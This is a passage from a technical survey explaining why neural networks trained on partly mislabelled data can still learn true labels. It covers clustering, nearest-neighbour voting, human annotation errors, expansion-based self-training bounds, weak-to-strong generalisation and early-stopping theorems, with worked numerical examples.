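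The model also produces clusters, because inputs with the same hidden values share a centre and a label. Three hidden variables give eight such clusters. Suppose 300 coordinates copy these variables, 100 for each, and each copy has the wrong sign with probability 0.2. Two members of the same cluster then have an average cosine similarity of 0.6² = 0.36, while members of different clusters average at most 0.12. These clusters fall between those of the tight and diffuse models, and their similarity of 0.36 is just below 3/8, the value at which fitting one mislabelled cat makes the prediction for another cat wrong.

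A single copy is unreliable, but a majority vote among 100 copies almost always gives the right hidden value. Extra coordinates add more copies but nothing new to learn. Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that, if the copies stay reliable enough as d grows, a simplified form of gradient descent can learn any rule on the hidden variables from a number of examples that grows only with the square of log d. In earlier analyses of inputs without such structure, the number of examples grows as a power of d.

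However, the guarantee uses many more neurons and training steps as the number of hidden variables, N, increases. The number of neurons is proportional to 2^N, the number of clusters of examples, and the number of training steps is proportional to 4^N, with new examples at each step. The model also has no wrong labels, so it shows how shared structure reduces the resources needed for learning, but not whether a network could resist label noise.

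### Genes, text and tables

Cornacchia and Massoulié also trained a network to sort about 12,000 cells into three types by the activity of their genes. The cell types formed well-separated groups, and the genes fell into correlated blocks. For a given number of training cells, giving the network more than 200 genes barely changed its accuracy. This fits the model, but the most variable genes were added first, so the later ones may have carried little information.

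Text and tabular data seem less likely than images to form clusters that share a label. In *Beyond Images*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022) estimated how often each class was mislabelled as each other class in seven tabular datasets and four text collections. The method they used relies on neighbours sharing a true label, so large errors suggest that they often don't. Its error on the image dataset CIFAR-10 is about 0.05, where 0 is perfect. On DBpedia, which sorts encyclopaedia entries into 14 topics, the error was between 0.06 and 0.08. On Yelp reviews, which have five possible star ratings, it was between 0.19 and 0.41.

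One reason may be that uninformative parts of a text, such as the word "the", distort its similarity to other texts. Giving such parts less weight cut the error on DBpedia to about 0.025 but barely helped on Yelp. Poor clustering may not be the only problem on Yelp, because two methods that don't compare neighbours did about as badly, and the original ratings may be noisy. Still, star ratings are a plausible example of classes that don't form separate clusters, since a four-star review can read much like a five-star one.

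## When wrong labels are outvoted by their neighbours

Even if the data are clustered, the second premise fails in any cluster where a wrong label is more common than the true one.

### A vote among neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples closest to a new input and predicts their most common label. Drory and colleagues propose that convolutional networks behave in much the same way, with closeness measured in the network's learned features. The network's class probabilities would then resemble the shares of each label among nearby training examples, and its predictions would be wrong only where a wrong label is the most common one nearby.

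To calculate how often that happens, suppose an experimenter redraws a fraction γ of the training labels, turning label k into label j with probability P(j | k). Let C(k) be the share of an input's neighbours whose true label is k. A neighbour can carry label j because j is its true label and the experimenter left it alone, or because the redraw produced j. The probability of seeing label j on a neighbour is therefore

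q_j = (1 − γ) · C(j) + γ · Σ_k P(j | k) · C(k).

If the K neighbours' labels are independent draws with these probabilities, the chance that label 1 appears n₁ times, label 2 appears n₂ times, and so on up to label L, is

K! / (n₁! · n₂! · … · n_L!) · q₁^n₁ · q₂^n₂ · … · q_L^n_L.

The true label wins the vote if its count is higher than every other label's. Summing this expression over all combinations of counts in which the true label wins gives the probability of a correct prediction, with ties counted as errors.

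The chance of a wrong vote is easy to calculate when all the neighbours share a true label and every changed label goes to the same wrong class, which Drory and colleagues call flip noise. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, a vote among 11 neighbours is wrong when six or more labels are flipped, which happens about 1.2% of the time. With three neighbours the vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, and with one neighbour 20%.

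Suppose there are ten classes and the experimenter redraws 80% of the labels uniformly from all ten. An example then has its true label 28% of the time, because 20% of labels are left alone and a tenth of the redrawn 80% come out correct by chance. Each of the other nine labels appears 8% of the time. The noise rate is 72%, but the true label is still three and a half times as common as any other. A vote among neighbours needs a large neighbourhood to recover the true label reliably. With 11 neighbours, the true label wins outright only about 52% of the time, while with 100 it wins more than 99% of the time.

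Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) prove a general result for two classes in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*. Let p be the probability that an input's true label is positive. If labels flip in both directions at the same rate τ, the probability of seeing a positive label differs from one half by (1 − 2τ)(p − ½), so noise below 50% shrinks the majority but never reverses it. The error of a K-nearest-neighbour classifier therefore approaches the lowest achievable as the data grow, provided that K, the number of neighbours consulted, also grows, but more slowly than the number of examples.

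Unequal flip rates can make the vote wrong however much data there is. If 40% of negative labels become positive and no positive labels change, the probability of seeing a positive label is 0.6p + 0.4, where p is the probability that the true label is positive. This is above one half whenever p is above 1/6, so the classifier predicts positive for every input with p between 1/6 and 1/2, even though negative is more likely. Inputs in a cluster with a single true label don't have this problem, because their p is 0 or 1. Gao and colleagues show that even then, a classifier that copies its single nearest neighbour ends up with an error rate equal to the noise rate.

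The guarantee is of little practical use for raw images. One term in the bound shrinks as (K/n)^(1/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a thousand times more data would reduce that term by less than 1%.

### Spread and concentrated noise

Drory and colleagues compared the voting formula with real classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It predicted the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers very well. For convolutional networks, it predicted the general shape of the accuracy curves. With uniformly redrawn labels, accuracy fell noticeably only when the redrawn share approached 90%. With flip noise, accuracy stayed high until the noise rate approached 50%, where the wrong label becomes as common as the true one.

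They also looked at the networks' output probabilities. With 30% of CIFAR-10's labels redrawn uniformly, the true class should have 73% of the labels in a typical neighbourhood and each other class 3%, and the networks' outputs were close to these values. This is weak evidence for a local vote, because when the noise is the same everywhere, any classifier that estimates probabilities well will give similar outputs, whether or not it relies on neighbours.

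Concentrated noise is a better test because the most common label then differs between clusters of the same class. The team took the features of a network trained on correct labels, divided each class into clusters, and gave every example in one cluster of each class the same wrong label. Dividing each class into ten clusters made about 10% of all labels wrong, and dividing it into two made about 50% wrong. If networks predict the most common label nearby, they should fail on test images from the corrupted clusters and succeed on the rest, so accuracy should be about one minus the noise rate. This prediction matches the team's MNIST result mentioned earlier, where accuracy was about 80% under 20% concentrated noise, compared with almost 100% under 20% spread noise.

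About four in five labels in each class were still correct, so a network that treated each digit as one group could have outvoted the errors. The drop to 80% shows that the network instead learned the corrupted cluster separately from the rest of its class, which fits Carbonnelle's finding that networks separate groups within a class. But the noise was extreme. Every label in the corrupted cluster was wrong, so the labels there gave no sign of the error.

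Partly concentrated noise can do even more damage. Suppose a dataset has two classes and ten clusters of 100 examples each, 200 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and each cluster is assigned the majority label among its examples.

| Where the 200 wrong labels are | Clusters lost | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in every cluster | 0 | 0% |
| 100 in each of two clusters | 2 | 20% |
| 51 in each of three clusters, the rest scattered elsewhere | 3 | 30% |

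In the last case, the wrong labels barely win each vote, so few of them are wasted and the error on new examples is higher than the noise rate.

The formula fits convolutional networks less well than nearest-neighbour classifiers, partly because nobody knows which K to use for a network. Drory and colleagues plotted a family of curves for different values of K, and the networks roughly followed them. When they directly compared a network's output for each test image with the labels of that image's neighbours, they chose the K between 10 and 300 that gave the best match, which makes a good match easier to get.

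They also stopped training early to prevent memorisation. The formula is much less accurate for networks trained until they fit every label, unless K is close to 1. With half of CIFAR-10's labels redrawn, a vote among just 11 neighbours would almost always be correct, so the formula does not predict the steady rise in test error that Zhang and Bengio's team found. The vote among neighbours therefore better describes what a network could learn from noisy labels than what it does after fitting all of them.

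### Which kind of noise people produce

Correctly labelled neighbours can easily outvote random errors, but the errors people make when labelling are not random. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers for each image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and taking the majority of the three reduced this to 9%. The team also made a deliberately bad set, called "worst", by choosing a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers had given one, which produced a noise rate of 40.2%.

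If all images were equally difficult and the workers made mistakes independently, about 44% of images would have at least one wrong label. The actual share was 40.2%, so by this rough measure errors were concentrated on particular images, but only moderately.

The workers also chose some wrong classes more than others, often confusing trucks with automobiles and animals with other animals. On CIFAR-100, where a single worker labelled each image and 40.2% of labels were wrong, images from most classes were mislabelled mainly as three or fewer other classes. Pine trees, shrews and streetcars were each given one particular wrong label more often than the right one. The minority premise fails for these classes, and more labels of the same kind would not help. However, some disagreements with the official labels are not really mistakes. For example, when a picture shows a man holding a flatfish,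 the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

Wei, Zhu and colleagues tested whether errors also depend on the image within a class by dividing each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters, using the features of a network trained on correct labels. The pattern of wrong labels differed between clusters of the same class by far more than chance could explain (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). This p-value shows that the noise is not uniform within a class, but not how large the differences are or whether a wrong label outnumbers the correct one in any cluster.

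In a second comparison, the team generated artificial noise with the same overall rate and the same confusions between classes as the human labels, but placed it at random within each class. They then trained a standard 34-layer network on the human labels and on the artificial ones to measure how much harm each kind of noise did.

| Training labels | Noise rate | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, matched random errors |
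|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, "worst" | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the human errors lowered accuracy by four to nine percentage points more than random errors of the same kind, and the only intended difference was which images had the wrong labels. This is good evidence that the location of errors matters outside deliberately extreme experiments. But 77.7% accuracy with 40% of labels wrong shows that the correct labels still outweighed the wrong ones in most places. On CIFAR-100, the difference was only about one point.

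The extra harm also depends on the training method. With DivideMix, which treats images with suspicious labels as unlabelled data, accuracy differed by less than 0.7 points between the two kinds of noise. So the images contained enough information to overcome most of the extra harm, but standard training did not use it.

Newer studies try to describe human errors more precisely. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a measurement whose errors depend on the annotator, the context and the item's difficulty. Artificial noise that depends on the input does not necessarily resemble human error. A common method chooses wrong labels by projecting an image's features onto random directions, but *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out that this may not produce the mistakes experts make. It instead chooses wrong labels using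 a model's predictions and uncertainty.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) generates label errors by degrading images and compares the resulting labels with CIFAR10-H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Mild degradation produced patterns of disagreement close to those among people, while severe degradation produced less similar ones. This suggests that ordinary human errors gather on somewhat unclear images more than in whole regions where everyone is wrong. CIFAR-10 may be a favourable case, though, because its classes are familiar. An annotator who believes that all poodles are cats, an example from Drory and colleagues, would produce concentrated noise even from clear pictures.

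### From clusters to neighbourhoods

The voting explanation relies on clusters, but real classes may not split neatly into them. The expansion condition instead requires every small part of a class to have many neighbours in the rest of the class. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses this condition to study a "student" network that learns from labels assigned by another model, its "teacher".

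Their definition starts from changes that should not affect an image's class, such as cropping, followed by any shift of at most a small distance r. Two inputs are neighbours if such changes can turn both into the same input. A class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if, for every set V that makes up at most a fraction a of the class,

P(neighbourhood of V) ≥ min(c · P(V), 1),

where P is the share of the class and the neighbourhood includes V itself. With c = 3, any 10% of the class must have a neighbourhood that covers at least 30% of it. A separate condition keeps different classes apart. The allowed changes may carry at most a small fraction μ of inputs into another class.

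In a tight cluster where all members are neighbours, any part of the cluster expands to the whole cluster in one step. Diffuse clusters can expand too. Suppose a class follows a normal distribution in d dimensions, with variance 1/d in each coordinate, and inputs are neighbours if they are at most 1/√d apart, one standard deviation of a single coordinate. A flat cut through the middle puts half the class on one side. Extending that half by one standard deviation takes in 84% of the class, about 1.7 times the original half. No other half of the class expands less, so Wei, Shen and colleagues can state (0.5, 1.5)-expansion for this example.

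With a million dimensions, neighbours in this example are at most 0.001 apart, while two typical training examples are about 1.4 apart. No two training examples are neighbours, so they cannot vote in the way Drory and colleagues describe. The condition concerns all possible inputs, including the many unseen ones that link one training example to another. Wei, Shen and colleagues illustrated this with images from a generative network. They searched everything the generator could produce and found correctly classified neighbours for images that a classifier got wrong. The closest matches in a sample of 100,000 generated images were much further away.

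### How a student corrects its teacher

Training examples are not neighbours of one another, so something else has to carry information between them. In the theorem of Wei, Shen and colleagues, the student has to fit the teacher's labels and also give neighbouring inputs the same answer. If the student copies a group of the teacher's mistakes, it must then make mistakes on the neighbours too.

Suppose a teacher labels 100 out of 1,000 cats as dogs, the class has c = 6, and the student always gives neighbours the same answer. If the student copies 50 of these mistakes, their neighbourhood contains at least 300 cats, and the student must call all of them dogs. At most 100 of them have a wrong label, so the student disagrees with the teacher on at least 200 correctly labelled cats, while copying the mistakes avoids only 50 disagreements. Copying more than 20 mistakes always adds more disagreements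 than it avoids. At 20 the two can be equal, because the neighbourhood may contain just 120 cats, 20 of them correctly labelled. A similar argument limits the student's errors on correctly labelled cats to 20, so it makes at most 40 errors where the teacher made 100.

In general, the best student's error is at most

2/(c − 1) · (teacher's error) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

The theorem requires that fewer than a third of the teacher's labels are wrong in each class and that c is above 3, which are demanding conditions. In the normal-distribution example, neighbourhoods have to be three times as wide, which gives c = 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class. If the classes are fully separate, the student of a teacher with a 16% error rate would then have an error rate of at most 6.4%.

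The expansion condition rules out small groups within a class that have no neighbours outside the group. If the teacher mislabelled an entire group like this, the student could copy the mistake without incurring a penalty elsewhere, as in the concentrated-noise experiments. If 5% of a class has wrong labels, any 5% of that class must expand to more than 15%, so an isolated cluster must contain more than 15% of the class. Even if all the wrong labels fell into one cluster, they would make up less than a third of it, so the condition implies that wrong labels are a minority in every cluster.

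Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, adapt the argument to students that are only consistent on average, meaning that they give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. They also point out that a given teacher always gives the same input the same label, so its mistakes are not random noise and follow a rule that the student may be able to learn.

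Their condition compares the examples that the teacher labels correctly with those it gets wrong. Any large set of correctly labelled examples that the student also gets right must have enough neighbours among the mislabelled ones. Here c is the share of the mislabelled examples that the set reaches, divided by the set's share of the correctly labelled examples. For a class in which the teacher's error rate is α and the student is fully consistent, the bound is

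student's true error ≤ student's disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2).

The student is guaranteed to outperform its teacher if its disagreement with the teacher is below 1.5cα. Without expansion, c is 0 and the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews from IMDb. Their teacher was a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of sentences. To estimate c, they used language models to paraphrase reviews and treated the paraphrases as neighbours.

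| True class | Estimated c | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but none, on balance, on positive ones. The theory predicts this difference, because the student disagreed with the teacher on 12% of negative reviews, below the threshold of 1.5 × 0.85 × 11% = 14%, and on 29% of positive reviews, above the threshold of 25%. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews with neither word, with errors of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. This is a single small test, and the estimates of c may be too high, because the team could not search every set of reviews for the one that expands least.

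A student that only counts words would have learned nothing beyond the teacher's rule, because it can match every label, right or wrong, by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". The teacher's errors are perfectly regular in terms of word counts, even though a mislabelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours when reviews are compared by meaning. Whether the same wrong labels are concentrated or spread out can therefore depend on the learner.

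### When better students copy worse teachers

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model (the student) learns from a weaker one (the teacher) and outperforms it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the original experiments, in which a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses a bound from Lang and colleagues to argue for reducing the teacher's error rate before the student learns from its labels.

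Expansion is only one possible reason for these gains, so a student that beats its teacher does not prove that the data satisfy expansion. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses simple networks in which the gains come from early stopping. The student learns the parts of the teacher's answers that are as simple as the true rule, and training ends before it learns the more complicated parts, which contain many of the mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* describes students that improve on their teachers without early stopping, even when both use the same family of linear models.

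*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student network with one nonlinear layer that learns from the labels of a linear teacher. With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but continued training can make it worse again. With little data, the student can fit all the labels, and whether it still predicts well depends on how many examples it has.

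More data from the same teacher does not always help either. A spurious correlation links a class to a feature that often accompanies it without defining it, such as a beach behind a water bird. A teacher that relies on the beach will repeatedly mislabel water birds photographed elsewhere, which is concentrated noise. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows for a linear model that a student with enough data always beats its teacher if the correlation is equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data it labels. If the two frequencies differ, the student can fail to improve on the teacher even with an unlimited number of its labels.

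## Why gradient descent fits tight clusters before mislabelled points

A correct majority in every cluster helps only if the network learns the majority label before it fits the mislabelled points. Gradient descent provably does this when the clusters are tight, because the network quickly learns what many similar examples have in common but takes a very long time to give nearly identical examples different answers.

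### A forerunner without wrong labels

Li and Liang studied tight clusters whose labels were all correct. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. Both the hidden and output weights start at random values, and stochastic gradient descent trains only the hidden layer. They proved that a wide enough network reaches any chosen error rate above zero on new examples. The number of training examples it needs depends on the number of classes, the number of clusters per class and the gap between classes, but not on the number of input dimensions. Training time grows only as a power of log m, even though a large enough m gives the network the capacity to fit any labels.

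The proof relies on each neuron having to change very little. A ReLU neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. If no neuron ever switched, the network's output would be a linear function of the hidden weights, which is easier to analyse. In a wide network, many neurons contribute to each output, so each one moves only slightly and few of them switch. For most neurons, the true gradient therefore equals a simplified one that uses the network's current outputs but keeps every neuron's initial on-off pattern. Li and Liang also show that this simplified gradient stays large as long as the error is large, so training cannot stall before the network has learned the classes.

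They checked this on artificial data with 20 clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Fewer than 10% of the on-off states changed during training, and the weights moved by less than a tenth of their starting length. The change in the weights consisted mostly of 20 independent patterns, matching the number of clusters. The results on MNIST were similar but less pronounced.

### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

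Li and colleagues (the two Lis are different people) added wrong labels. Their data are the clusterable dataset described earlier, with K clusters of radius ε₀, labels between −1 and 1 that differ by at least δ between classes, and at most a fraction ρ of wrong labels in each cluster. The network's output for an input x is

f(x) = Σ v_r · φ(w_r · x),

where the sum runs over m hidden neurons. Half of the output weights v_r equal 1/√m and the other half −1/√m, and they never change. Gradient descent trains the hidden weights w_r from random starting values to reduce the squared error. The function φ has to be smooth, which rules out ReLU itself but allows a rounded version of it, log(1 + e^z).

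The network can learn the clusters only if it can tell their centres apart. To measure this, Li and colleagues compute a number for every pair of centres c_i and c_j:

Σ_ij = (c_i · c_j) · E[φ′(c_i · g) · φ′(c_j · g)].

Here g is a random vector of standard normal numbers, φ′ is the derivative of φ, and E is the average over g. The first factor is the cosine similarity of the two centres, and the second measures how much the same neurons respond to both. The products for all pairs of centres form a K-by-K matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue, κ, is zero if two centres coincide and small if some clusters are hard to distinguish. For centres that point in random directions, κ is roughly constant.

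One more quantity matters, the largest singular value ‖C‖ of the matrix whose rows are the centres. Its square is close to 1 when the centres are nearly at right angles to one another, and rises to K as they crowd together. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem has these conditions:

- **Width:** the network has at least K²‖C‖⁴/κ⁴ hidden neurons.
- **Tightness:** the cluster radius ε₀ is at most δκ²/K².
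- **Noise:** at most a fraction ρ = δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong.
- **Stopping time:** training ends after about ‖C‖²/κ steps.

With high probability over the random starting weights, the stopped network then gives the true label to every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and to every new input within ε₀ of a cluster centre. Giving the true label means that the network's output is closer to that label's number than to any other label's.

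Neither the width nor the stopping time depends on the number of training examples, but the width is still large. For 100 clusters, K²‖C‖⁴ is between 10,000 and 100 million, before applying the constants and dividing by κ⁴.

With the labels +1 and −1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in every cluster can be wrong. The limit falls quickly with more classes because all the labels have to fit between −1 and 1. Ten evenly spaced labels have δ = 2/9, which allows only 2.8% of the labels in each cluster to be wrong. This drop comes from giving the network a single output, so that an average of the labels for birds and deer can look like the label for a cat, and has little to do with the difficulty of the task.

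### Ten pictures, two of them mislabelled

The earlier example of ten ginger cats, two of them labelled "dog", relied on the assumption that the network first responds to what the pictures share. This assumption follows from how gradient descent works on similar examples.

The Jacobian J has one row for each training example, containing the derivatives of the network's output on that example with respect to every weight. The inner product of two rows is the kernel value of the two examples. It measures how far a step that changes the output on one of them also changes the output on the other. The residual r lists the errors on all the training examples, output minus label. For small steps, one step of gradient descent with learning rate λ turns it into approximately

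(I − λJJᵀ) r,

where I is the identity matrix and JJᵀ is the table of all kernel values.

Suppose each of ten pictures has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.99 with each of the other nine. If all ten outputs are wrong by the same amount, the corrections reinforce one another, and the error shrinks at a rate of 1 + 9 × 0.99 = 9.91. If the errors add up to zero, the corrections largely cancel. Lowering the output on a mislabelled picture lowers it on the correctly labelled ones by 99% as much, and training on their labels raises it again. Such errors shrink at a rate of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. These two rates are the eigenvalues of the kernel table.

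Each of the ten labels is the sum of a shared part, +0.6, and a deviation, which is +0.4 for the eight correct labels and −1.6 for the two wrong ones. The deviations add up to zero, so gradient descent fits the shared part 991 times faster than the deviations. With a learning rate of 0.01 and outputs that start at zero, each step removes 9.91% of the remaining error in the shared part but only 0.01% of the remaining error in the deviations.

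The table shows the outputs during training, with positive values meaning "cat". It includes two new pictures. One has a kernel value of 0.99 with all ten training pictures, and the other has the same values except for 0.995 with one of the mislabelled pictures.

| Steps | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled | New picture | New picture closer to a mislabelled one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
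| 50 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 4,700 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 30,000 | 0.98 | −0.92 | 0.60 | −0.16 |

The network predicts "cat" for all ten training pictures from the first step until about step 4,700. If training stops during this period, every picture gets its true label, and the period is so long that the exact stopping point hardly matters.

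The prediction for the new picture that is equally similar to all ten training pictures stays at 0.60 even after the network has fitted the wrong labels, because the corrections cancel out. In a model of this kind, a prediction is a weighted sum of the new picture's kernel values with the training pictures. Fitting the deviations completely adds about 40 to the weight of each correctly labelled picture and subtracts 160 from that of each mislabelled one. An extra similarity of just 0.005 to a mislabelled picture therefore lowers the prediction by 0.8, which is enough to change it from cat to dog. Stopping training early prevents this because the weights have not yet grown large.

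### From ten pictures to a whole dataset

The proof by Li and colleagues extends this argument to K clusters. It starts from the extreme case in which ε₀ is zero and every input sits exactly on its cluster's centre. All members of a cluster then have identical rows in the Jacobian, so gradient descent can only change their outputs together. The Jacobian has K singular values above zero, one for each cluster. (Its singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, so they determine how fast training fits each pattern of errors.) Li and colleagues split what the network still has to fit into two parts:

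given labels − outputs = (true labels − outputs) + (given labels − true labels).

The difference between the true labels and the outputs is the same for every member of a cluster. It lies entirely along the directions with large singular values, so training removes it quickly. The difference between the given labels and the true labels is zero except on the mislabelled examples, and most of it lies along directions where the singular values are zero.

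A little of the noise falls in the fast directions, because wrong labels shift a cluster's average. Two labels differ by at most 2, and at most a fraction ρ of a cluster's labels are wrong, so the shift is at most 2ρ. In the cat example it is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, the difference between the true label of 1 and the average of 0.6. The proof allows another 2ρ of error because training ends after a finite number of steps. The outputs are then within 4ρ of the true labels, which is no more than half the distance between two labels if ρ is at most δ/8.

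The 25% limit for two classes comes from the proof. If a fraction ρ of a cluster's labels are wrong, their average is 1 − 2ρ times the true label, so its sign is correct as long as fewer than half are wrong. Training for longer would bring the outputs closer to that average and allow a larger fraction of wrong labels.

If every input sits exactly on a cluster centre, early stopping is unnecessary. The network gives identical inputs identical outputs, so it cannot fit the wrong labels however long it trains.

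When the members of a cluster differ slightly, the singular values that were zero become small positive numbers. The bounds in the proof imply that, ignoring constants, training fits even the slowest cluster pattern at least about κ/(Kε₀²) times faster than it fits deviations within clusters. Making the clusters ten times smaller therefore makes those deviations about a hundred times slower to fit.

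To prove this, Li and colleagues compare two training runs that start from the same weights. One uses the real inputs and the other replaces each input with its cluster centre. The outputs of the two runs differ by at most an amount proportional to ε₀ and to the number of steps. The clusters have to be so small because the real run must stay close to the run on the centres until the latter has learned the cluster averages. For larger clusters, the proof shows only that the share of training examples with wrong predictions is at most proportional to ε₀K/δ.

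The printed proof contains a small mistake here. It adds a drift of up to δ/4 to the error of 4ρ, and the total is guaranteed to be below δ/2 only if ρ is under δ/16. Slightly longer training and slightly smaller clusters would restore the stated limit of δ/8, so the conclusion still holds with different constants.

### How far the weights have to move

The weights must move a distance of order δ/ε₀ to fit two labels that differ by δ on inputs ε₀ apart. This is because a network with random starting weights gives both inputs nearly the same output, and moving the weights by a distance D widens the gap between the outputs by at most a constant times ε₀ × D. A single wrong label is enough to require this movement.

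The weights must move further to fit more wrong labels, by a distance of at least order √s · δ/ε₀ if a cluster contains s of them. Learning only the cluster averages takes a distance of order √(K/κ), which does not grow as the clusters get tighter. For example, 100 clusters might each contain 100 examples, ten of them mislabelled, with labels +1 and −1, a radius of 0.01 and κ close to 1. Ignoring constants, the weights then move about 10 units to learn the averages and at least 630 to fit every label. In the cat example, treated as a linear model, the exact distances are 0.6 for the shared part alone and 25.3 for all ten labels.

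In this setting, early stopping works by keeping the weights close to their starting values. Li and colleagues suggest that a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights could do the same. They trained a small convolutional network on 3,000 MNIST images and found that the weights moved further when more of the labels were wrong.

### Experiments beyond the theorem's conditions

The larger MNIST experiment by Li and colleagues used 50,000 images and a network with 4.8 million weights. With half of the labels redrawn, a network that gave every image its true label would agree with only about 55% of the training labels. With early stopping, agreement with the training labels fell in a straight line as the noise increased, as it would for such a network, while test accuracy stayed high.

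They also tested the theorem's data model with clusters that were not tight. They placed 400 points around two centres in 20 dimensions, each point 0.5 units from its centre, so two points in the same cluster could be one unit apart. This was also the smallest distance allowed between the centres. About 15% of the labels were wrong. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons classified the points well within the first few steps, and at step 80 the losses on correct and wrong labels were still clearly different. By step 4,500 the network had overfitted. So wrong labels can take much longer to fit even when the clusters are fairly loose, though this experiment had only two clusters.

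The team trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with early stopping and measured the loss on each training image. If the network has not fitted the wrong labels, the loss on them should be high. With 30% of the labels redrawn, the losses on clean and corrupted examples formed two nearly separate groups, but with 50% redrawn the groups overlapped.

The most direct test of the proof's mechanism measured the Jacobian of a CIFAR-10 network with about 270,000 weights on 10,000 pictures of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 of its singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest one. Gradient descent fits each pattern at a speed proportional to the square of its singular value, so it should fit the remaining patterns at least 100 times more slowly than the fastest one. The singular values had a similar distribution before and after training, so training did not create this structure.

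This is good evidence that a real network has a few fast directions and very many slow ones. It is weaker evidence for clusters, because inputs spread smoothly over a low-dimensional surface can produce the same kind of distribution. It also does not show whether the true labels lie along the fast directions. Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019) checked this in deep networks in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, and found that most of the label information lay along the fast directions and that label noise fell on the slow ones. A later method for selecting correctly labelled examples builds on the same property.

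### How much of this applies to real networks

The theorem uses distances between raw inputs, but photographs cluster in learned features, not in raw pixels. The network in the theorem has only one hidden layer and its weights stay close to their starting values, so its features barely change. The proof therefore explains what happens when the clusters are already there, but not how a network finds them in photographs.

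The limit on wrong labels is also stricter than it looks, because it applies to every cluster. Suppose there are two classes and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. A cluster of 100 examples then has about a 9% chance of containing more than 25 wrong labels, which would exceed the theorem's limit. Among 100 such clusters, several will probably exceed it, even though correct labels are a comfortable majority in all of them. With 100 clusters of 1,000 examples each, the chance that any exceeds the limit is below 1%. In practice, nobody knows κ, so the formula for the stopping time can't be used to decide when to stop.

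Oymak and colleagues, a team that included all three authors of the original theorem, removed several of these restrictions. Their network has a separate output for each class, so the classes no longer have to share one number line. One version of their theorem allows any starting weights, including those of a network that has already learned useful features from other data. The data need not form clusters at all. Instead, one chooses a cutoff for the singular values of the Jacobian and calls the directions above it the information space and those below it the nuisance space. The bound on the test error then has two main parts. One is

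2‖y_N‖/√n,

where y_N is the part of the training labels that lies in the nuisance space and n is the number of examples. The other part grows with the distance that the weights move. If the labels lie almost entirely in the information space and the Jacobian has only a few large singular values, the bound can be small even for a network of moderate width.

This more general result gives a weaker guarantee when labels are noisy. Suppose two classes form tight clusters in which 20% of the labels are wrong, and the information space contains exactly the patterns that are constant within each cluster. The average squared length of a label's deviation from its cluster's average is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the formula gives a bound of 2 × √0.32 ≈ 1.13. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here, whereas the original theorem guarantees correct predictions. The newer result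 is therefore a better explanation of why structured data are easy to learn than of why networks are robust to wrong labels.

Its version for clusters also has strict conditions. For ten classes with five clusters each, it requires only about 500 examples, ignoring constant factors. But the required width grows with the eighth power of the number of classes and the fourth power of the number of clusters per class, which comes to more than 60 billion neurons. The typical distance of an input from its cluster's centre must also be less than the number of classes divided by the number of examples. With 50,000 examples that limit is 0.0002, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. More data should not make the problem harder, so this condition probably comes from the method of proof.

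*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) drops the requirement that the weights stay near their starting values. It analyses a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU whose inputs have two patches. One patch contains a signal, +μ or −μ depending on the true class, and the other contains random noise. A constant fraction of the labels, below one half in each class, are wrong. The paper proves that training has two stages. By the end of the first, the network predicts the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. In the second, it fits at least a constant fraction of the wrong labels.

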